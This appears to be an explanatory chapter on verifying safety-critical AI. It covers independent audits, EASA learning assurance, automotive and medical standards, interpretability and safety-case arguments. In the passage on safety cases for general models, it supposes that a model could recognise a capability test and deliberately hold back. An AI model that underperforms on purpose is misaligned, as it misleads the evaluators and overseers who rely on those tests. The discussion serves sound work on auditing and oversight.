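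Darkness is much less of a problem for a lidar, which supplies its own light, than for a camera, but heavy snow can affect both. Their networks may also have been trained on labels from the same people, who never marked a person lying in the road. If both signals pass through the same tracking program, a fault there can disable both.

Separate training data help with mistakes that come from the data, such as a wrong label or a misleading cue found at only one hospital, but not with situations missing from both datasets.

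Using different methods can make checks more independent. A verifier can catch failures on inputs too rare to come up in a road test, while a road test doesn't depend on a mathematical model of the road. But if both methods use the same mistaken specification, an unsafe system can still pass both.

Testers can easily underestimate coincident failures if they treat agreement between systems as evidence that both are correct. If a camera system and a radar system both miss a pedestrian, their logs contain no disagreement for an engineer to investigate. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier software experiments had this defect because the researchers assumed an output was correct whenever two versions agreed. To count joint misses, testers need another source of truth, such as a test track where they know each person's position.

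### Independent organisations

IEEE 1012, the engineering standard for verification and validation, defines technical, managerial and financial independence. For technical independence, the checkers must not have taken part in the development. They use their own tools where they can, and test any they share with the developers. For managerial independence, a separate organisation must decide what to check, how and when, and must be free to report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence prevents the developers from ending an awkward investigation by cutting its funds. NASA runs its independent verification and validation programme separately from its development projects.

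The late discoveries on the Space Shuttle and the space station are good reasons to want independent checks, but their benefit is hard to measure. A list of faults found by an independent team doesn't show how many the developers would have found later, and the projects that receive independent checks are often the most difficult ones.

People in separate organisations can make the same mistakes. In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, the two universities were 3,000 miles apart and their students didn't know each other, yet the common faults involved programs from both. A student with no professional experience and a programmer with more than ten years of it made faults that caused their programs to fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who design tests may also overlook the same cases as people who write programs. They cite a study of eight program versions in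 which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together.

The strongest reason to have an outside team check the system is probably that it is under less pressure to ignore a failed test the week before a launch. It may still misunderstand the geometry of a circle, just as the developers did.

### Hiring outside auditors

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. They also agreed to form internal safety teams by that date and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post in December 2026. Each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

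The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the dated commitments that Stan lists covers what an auditor may examine or publish. Under the IEEE definition, an auditor whom the company chooses and can dismiss lacks financial independence, and has managerial independence only if the contract provides it. Congress may eventually set firmer terms. A June 2026 discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a subtitle on independent verification.

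The access an auditor needs depends on the question:

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| How does the system behave on the auditor's own tests? | The exact version in use, including its filters and tools |
| Does a rule hold for every input in a region? | The network's weights |
| Did the test questions leak into training? | A way to search the training data |
| Does the company's monitoring catch bad behaviour? | Logs, written reasoning and permission to stage failures |
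| Could a model cause harm before its release? | Models that only the company's staff use |
| Would retraining give the same behaviour? | The training code and data, or several retrained copies |

An auditor with only the access in the first row could do useful work but couldn't answer the other questions. The auditor also needs continued access after the first report, because a new version of the system may behave differently.

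### What an outsider can miss

Ignoring the design can make a fault harder to find, because knowledge of the design often shows where to look. One program in the 1986 experiment contained a wrong index, so it combined one point's horizontal position with another's vertical position. This fault made the program fail on 1,297 of the million inputs. A set of 200 random tests had only about a 23 per cent chance of exposing it, but a careful reader could have found it in a single line of code.

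Nobody can read a network's weights in this way, but knowing the design of the surrounding system can still help a tester. Someone who knew about the jump in the collision-avoidance networks' angle input would test encounters on either side of it, and someone who knew about the ink around the skin lesions would test photographs without it. An outsider who knew nothing about the design or the data might need a great many tests to find either fault.

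Auditors can use the design to choose tests without making the results depend on the design. Whether the aircraft stay 500 feet apart has nothing to do with who suggested the encounter. But auditors who begin with the developers' documents risk spending their limited time on hazards the developers had already considered.

Auditors can reduce this danger by writing and running a first set of tests before they read the design documents, then using the documents to write more. They should record which set exposed each fault. If the later tests expose many serious faults that the first set missed, the auditors have good reason to distrust any earlier audit of a similar system done without access to its design.

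## Design records, standards and the safety case

Regulators have relied for decades on the kind of evidence that auditors find in developers' design documents. These documents record what the developers required of a system, how they built it and what they changed when a test failed. Nobody can trace a requirement through a network's weights as they can through code, so regulators have had to decide what else the records should contain.

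### Learning assurance

Aviation regulators call their approach learning assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set it out in detail in Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. The approach turns the V-model of development into a W. Engineers still work down from requirements and back up through tests, but in between they prepare data, train a network and check it, then check it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware.

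Developers first list the conditions in which the network will operate, such as altitude, weather or camera blur from vibration, and give each a range. They then write requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labelling and protection from corruption, and for how well the data represents those conditions.

Developers can check for gaps by dividing the range of each input into intervals and counting the examples in each of the resulting boxes. For the collision-avoidance networks, ten intervals for each of the five inputs would give 100,000 boxes. The strong-right rule applies in only about a dozen of them, and to less than a ten-thousandth of each. A data set with 1,000 evenly spread examples in every box, or 100 million in all, would easily pass this check but would probably contain no example to which the rule applies. The method finds large gaps but can miss small ones, so developers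 who want examples for a particular rule have to collect them deliberately.

Next, developers divide the data into three sets: one to adjust the weights, one to choose between networks, and one to test the final choice. In safety-related systems, the test set must not share any example with the other two. EASA warns that developers who respond to a failed test by changing the data or the training may need a new test set. The error bound from a held-out test assumes that its examples played no part in any choice. Nobody can confirm that by inspecting the finished network, so an outsider who doesn't trust the developers' records has to collect fresh examples.

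EASA allows an exception for a network that imitates a more detailed model, as the collision-avoidance networks imitate their table. The test data for such a network may come entirely from that model, and so can include the model's mistakes.

#### Records of training

Developers also have to explain their choice of loss function, keep the training curves and show that they can reproduce the result. EASA asks them to analyse how sensitive the result is to changes in the training data, and suggests they also consider the random starting weights. A thorough applicant would run something like the seed experiments of D'Amour and colleagues.

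EASA also wants a limit on how much worse the network could perform in use than in training. Statistical learning theory offers one that depends on the complexity of the network. With $n$ training examples and probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the two error rates is less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2n/d) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $d$, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of examples that this type of network could label in every possible way. Suppose $d$ is 13,000, one for each weight in a collision-avoidance network, though the true value is probably higher. With a million training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 26 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 1.6 billion examples. A separate test on a million examples gives a margin of 0.12 points, however complex the network is.

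EASA acknowledges that limits of the first kind are often too loose for neural networks, and says that developers can meanwhile get limits from a large test set. So even within learning assurance, the stronger evidence here comes from a calculation that doesn't depend on how developers built the network.

#### Checks on the trained network

After training, developers measure the network's accuracy on the test set and test it against each requirement. They add sensor noise to see whether its answers are stable, and try rare conditions, inputs from outside the intended domain and inputs designed to mislead it. The tests must cover every pair of operating conditions. Bak and Tran had already proved the rounded collision-avoidance system safe for every encounter within a range of speeds when EASA judged in 2024 that formal proofs were promising but seemed limited to local evaluations, so that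 judgment was too pessimistic for very small networks.

An outsider with a copy of the network could repeat these checks with new examples, but the checks make up only about a third of EASA's 16 objectives for the learning process. Most of the others concern what the developers did. A developer could meet all the objectives about data and training and still produce a network that turns left when it should turn right.

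The records still help investigators find the cause of a fault, and they identify which network is on the aircraft, but they can't replace a check of what the network does. EASA applies a similar principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a tool may not need formal qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". If people rely on the output without such a check, they have to qualify the tool.

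### Aviation's unfinished rules

In late 2026 these documents were still guidance and drafts. EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

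In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds operations with no human present and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

Industry is writing a companion standard through SAE International and EUROCAE, which will call it ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, gave June 2026 as the publication date and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target date of 31 December.

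The first edition will cover only supervised learning, only networks that stop learning before deployment, and only functions that need assurance level C or lower. Aviation uses levels A and B for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The turn adviser steers an aircraft away from others, so it could well need one of those levels, in which case developers couldn't use the new standard for it.

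That limit is sensible, given how the standard treats safety. According to the presentation, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This suits a function whose occasional errors the rest of the aircraft can tolerate, but not a rule that must hold on every input.

### Road vehicles and medical devices

Carmakers ran into the same problem with ISO 26262, their main standard for preventing harm from faulty electronics and software. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops with experts from the Swedish vehicle industry. The workshops confirmed that the standard fitted neural networks badly. The standard calls for inspecting source code and measuring how much of the code the tests run. Participants didn't know what complete test coverage would mean for a network, or whether they could treat a wrong classification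 like a random hardware failure.

The researchers also surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, of whom only 20 worked mainly on vehicles and 14 worked in aerospace. Twenty-nine said their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features that rely on machine learning, and ten thought their organisations were well prepared. Respondents considered simulated tests the most promising remedy and ranked guidelines for the development process second from last. The researchers recruited people through their own network and LinkedIn, and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the results show what these practitioners thought at the time but give little evidence about which remedies work.

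Borg and colleagues expected that new standards would be needed to close the gap, and several have since appeared. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the older safety standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must later review. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system working as designed. UL 4600, for autonomous vehicles, requires a complete safety case but sets no maximum crash rate, so developers have to defend their own target.

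The FDA's draft lifecycle guidance covers AI-enabled medical devices from design to monitoring in use. Under separate guidance, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will retrain the model, test it and judge the results. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

| Document | Published | Evidence that depends on the developer's process | Evidence from the finished system |
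|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Data requirements, separation of data sets, training records | Tests against requirements, tests on the aircraft's hardware |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Derivation of safety requirements, management of data sets | Tests of the AI part and the vehicle, monitoring in use |
| ISO 21448 | June 2022 | Analysis of conditions that could trigger harm | Tests in known dangerous situations, searches for unknown ones |
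| UL 4600 | April 2020 (first edition) | Hazard analysis, development records | Test results, measurements in service that show whether claims still hold |
| FDA draft on lifecycle | January 2025 | Descriptions of the model, its data and risk management | Validation on separate data, monitoring in use |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | December 2024 | List of changes, retraining method | Performance tests of each changed version |

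The last column does not depend on how the developers trained the network, but the developers still usually choose and run the tests. UL 4600 does the most to address this by also requiring an independent assessment.

The FDA's plans for changes depend most heavily on process. The regulator approves a method for producing versions that don't yet exist, and the main safeguard is a test that the manufacturer runs on each new version. This is a reasonable trade-off if it brings corrections to patients sooner, but it makes keeping test data separate even more important, since a manufacturer may be tempted to reuse the same test cases each time.

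### Looking inside a network

All these documents compensate for the lack of a link between a network's design and its behaviour. Interpretability researchers try to explain what the parts of a trained network do, which might restore some of that link.

One obstacle has been the standard view that a single neuron mixes several unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers separately found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

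If these findings hold for other networks, engineers could recover part of the backward trace. A neuron that responds to surgical ink in a skin-cancer network would resemble code that matches no requirement. An engineer who found such a neuron could test the network on photographs with and without ink. EASA already treats explanations of a model as extra support for the claim that it has no unintended functions.

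Verification requires much more than knowing the main function of nine-tenths of the neurons, because a verified property must hold for every input in a region. A neuron's main function summarises its behaviour on the inputs that researchers examined, and a rare input could activate it for another reason. The remaining tenth of the neurons can also change the answer.

Even with a perfect description of every neuron, engineers would still have to prove properties of the network as a whole. In the two-unit network used earlier to explain proofs, one unit measures how far the first input exceeds the second, and the other measures the reverse. Both are completely understandable, but proving that their sum never exceeds 1.5 still requires working out which values they can take together.

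Interpretability could make such calculations easier. Suppose researchers could prove that a group of neurons computes the closing speed of two aircraft to within 1 per cent, for every input in the region. A verifier could then replace the group with that short description, allow for the error, and calculate limits for the rest of the network. This would count as verification because the error limit would be proved, not inferred from someone's interpretation of the neurons. Findings that most neurons have one main function make this approach more plausible, but they don't prove the error limit.

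### Joining unlike evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It combines evidence that can't be averaged into a score, such as a verifier's proof, a fleet's crash rate and a developer's training log.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence, or a set of sub-claims, to a larger claim. Each piece of evidence only has to support its own sub-claim, and the argument has to show that the sub-claims together are sufficient to support the larger claim.

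For example, the top claim in a small safety case for the turn adviser is that the aircraft will stay at least 500 feet from an intruder at the same altitude. The claim covers encounters with a single intruder while the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the speed range for which Bak and Tran proved a version of the system with rounded inputs safe.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
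| 500 feet is enough separation | Accident studies, review by pilots and controllers | Validation |
| Under the proof's assumptions, the advice always keeps that distance | Bak and Tran's proof | Proof |
| Real intruders and sensors behave as the proof assumes | Radar records of past encounters, sensor tests in flight | Operating records and tests |
| The aircraft runs the same networks with the same rounding | Version records, comparison of outputs on the aircraft's hardware | Design records and tests |
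| The system gives advice only in the stated conditions | A monitor that checks speed and traffic and hands over to a pilot | Check during operation |

Of these entries, only the proof exists, and an applicant would have to supply the others. The version records matter because a proof about one trained network doesn't carry over to a retrained one.

If the sub-claims together imply the top claim, their doubts add up. Let $p_i$ be the probability that sub-claim $i$ is false. Then

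$$\Pr(\text{top claim is false}) \;\le\; p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_5.$$

This limit holds whether or not the sub-claims fail independently. If four of them each have a 1 per cent chance of being false and the fifth has a 30 per cent chance, the limit is 34 per cent. Making the proof certain would lower the limit only to 33 per cent, so the effort should go to the weakest sub-claim.

#### A doubt that could defeat the case

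The weakest sub-claim here is probably the one about intruders, because Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flies straight. A pilot who sees another aircraft approaching has good reason to turn. An intruder flying at 400 feet per second and turning at 3 degrees per second is about 1,000 feet to the side of its original path after ten seconds, which is twice the separation the case is supposed to guarantee.

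Assuming straight flight suited Bak and Tran's main purpose, which was to show that the original system was unsafe. A near-collision is more convincing if it happens in conditions that favour the system. The same assumption weakens a proof of safety, which has to cover unfavourable conditions too.

Specialists call this kind of doubt a defeater. An applicant could answer it by repeating the proof for every turn an intruder might make, although the proof might then fail. The applicant could also restrict the system to airspace where intruders can't turn, if such airspace exists. Until the applicant resolves the doubt, the case doesn't support its top claim, however reliable the verifier is.

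A safety case that survived its defeaters could also justify the initial confidence needed for conservative Bayesian inference, which lets engineers draw stronger conclusions from a short operating record.

### Safety cases for general AI models

The turn adviser has five inputs, five possible outputs and a fixed purpose. Lee and colleagues explain why it is harder to make a safety case for a general model. Developers discover many of its abilities after training, so they can't list all the hazards in advance. Testers often have no agreed right answer to compare its output with. When a company builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may also change the model, which can immediately make the evidence out of date.

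Lee and colleagues offer reusable patterns for these problems. If no right answer exists, the claim can be comparative, for instance that an AI system creates no more risk than the process it replaces. They apply their approach to a government system that helps evaluate tenders. A comparative claim needs a measured baseline, as the driverless-taxi comparisons did, but nobody has measured the error rates of many of the human processes that AI might replace. For example, it is hard to test whether a system is no worse than officials at evaluating tenders if nobody knows how often officials misjudge them.

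For models that change, Lee and colleagues link each claim to current measurements, so that new results can reopen the argument. This is sensible, but it works only for harms that someone is measuring. For example, a dashboard that counted only collisions would have continued to show a claim about school buses as supported.

Another type of argument is that a model is unable to do serious harm. Lee and colleagues cite a template by Goemans and colleagues that makes this argument for cyberattacks. The evidence is mainly tests that the model fails, so the argument also needs the sub-claim that the testers got the model's best performance. A failing score alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the ability, had poor tools, or recognised the test and held back.

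In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that it has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments, and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Adding the earlier review is an improvement on reviewing only public releases, because a model can do damage inside a company. But a company that approves its own safety case is judging its own work, so much depends on whether the reviewers, or the outside auditors it has agreed to hire, can stop a model from moving forward.

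### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Nancy Leveson made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of confirmation bias, people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

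The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane. A Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because the type had flown for decades. They treated the safety case as paperwork, and it missed the dangers that led to the fire.

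Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the danger is real. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, makes the search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, part of the method. Reviewers record each doubt beside the claim it threatens, and the case isn't finished until someone has resolved the doubt or openly accepted the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. Suppose a safe system passes a test 99 per cent of the time and an unsafe one passes it 90 per cent of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by only 1.1. Ten passes on independent tests of this kind would look impressive in a report but would multiply the odds by only about 2.6.

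The reply convincingly describes what a good safety case should contain, but it doesn't remove the incentive that worries Leveson. Developers who want approval can fill the record with weak doubts that they know how to answer. A better arrangement would have a separate team write the strongest case that the system is unsafe, and reward it for succeeding. Bak and Tran took a similar approach when they traced near-collisions backwards, which exposed dangers that random simulation had mostly missed.
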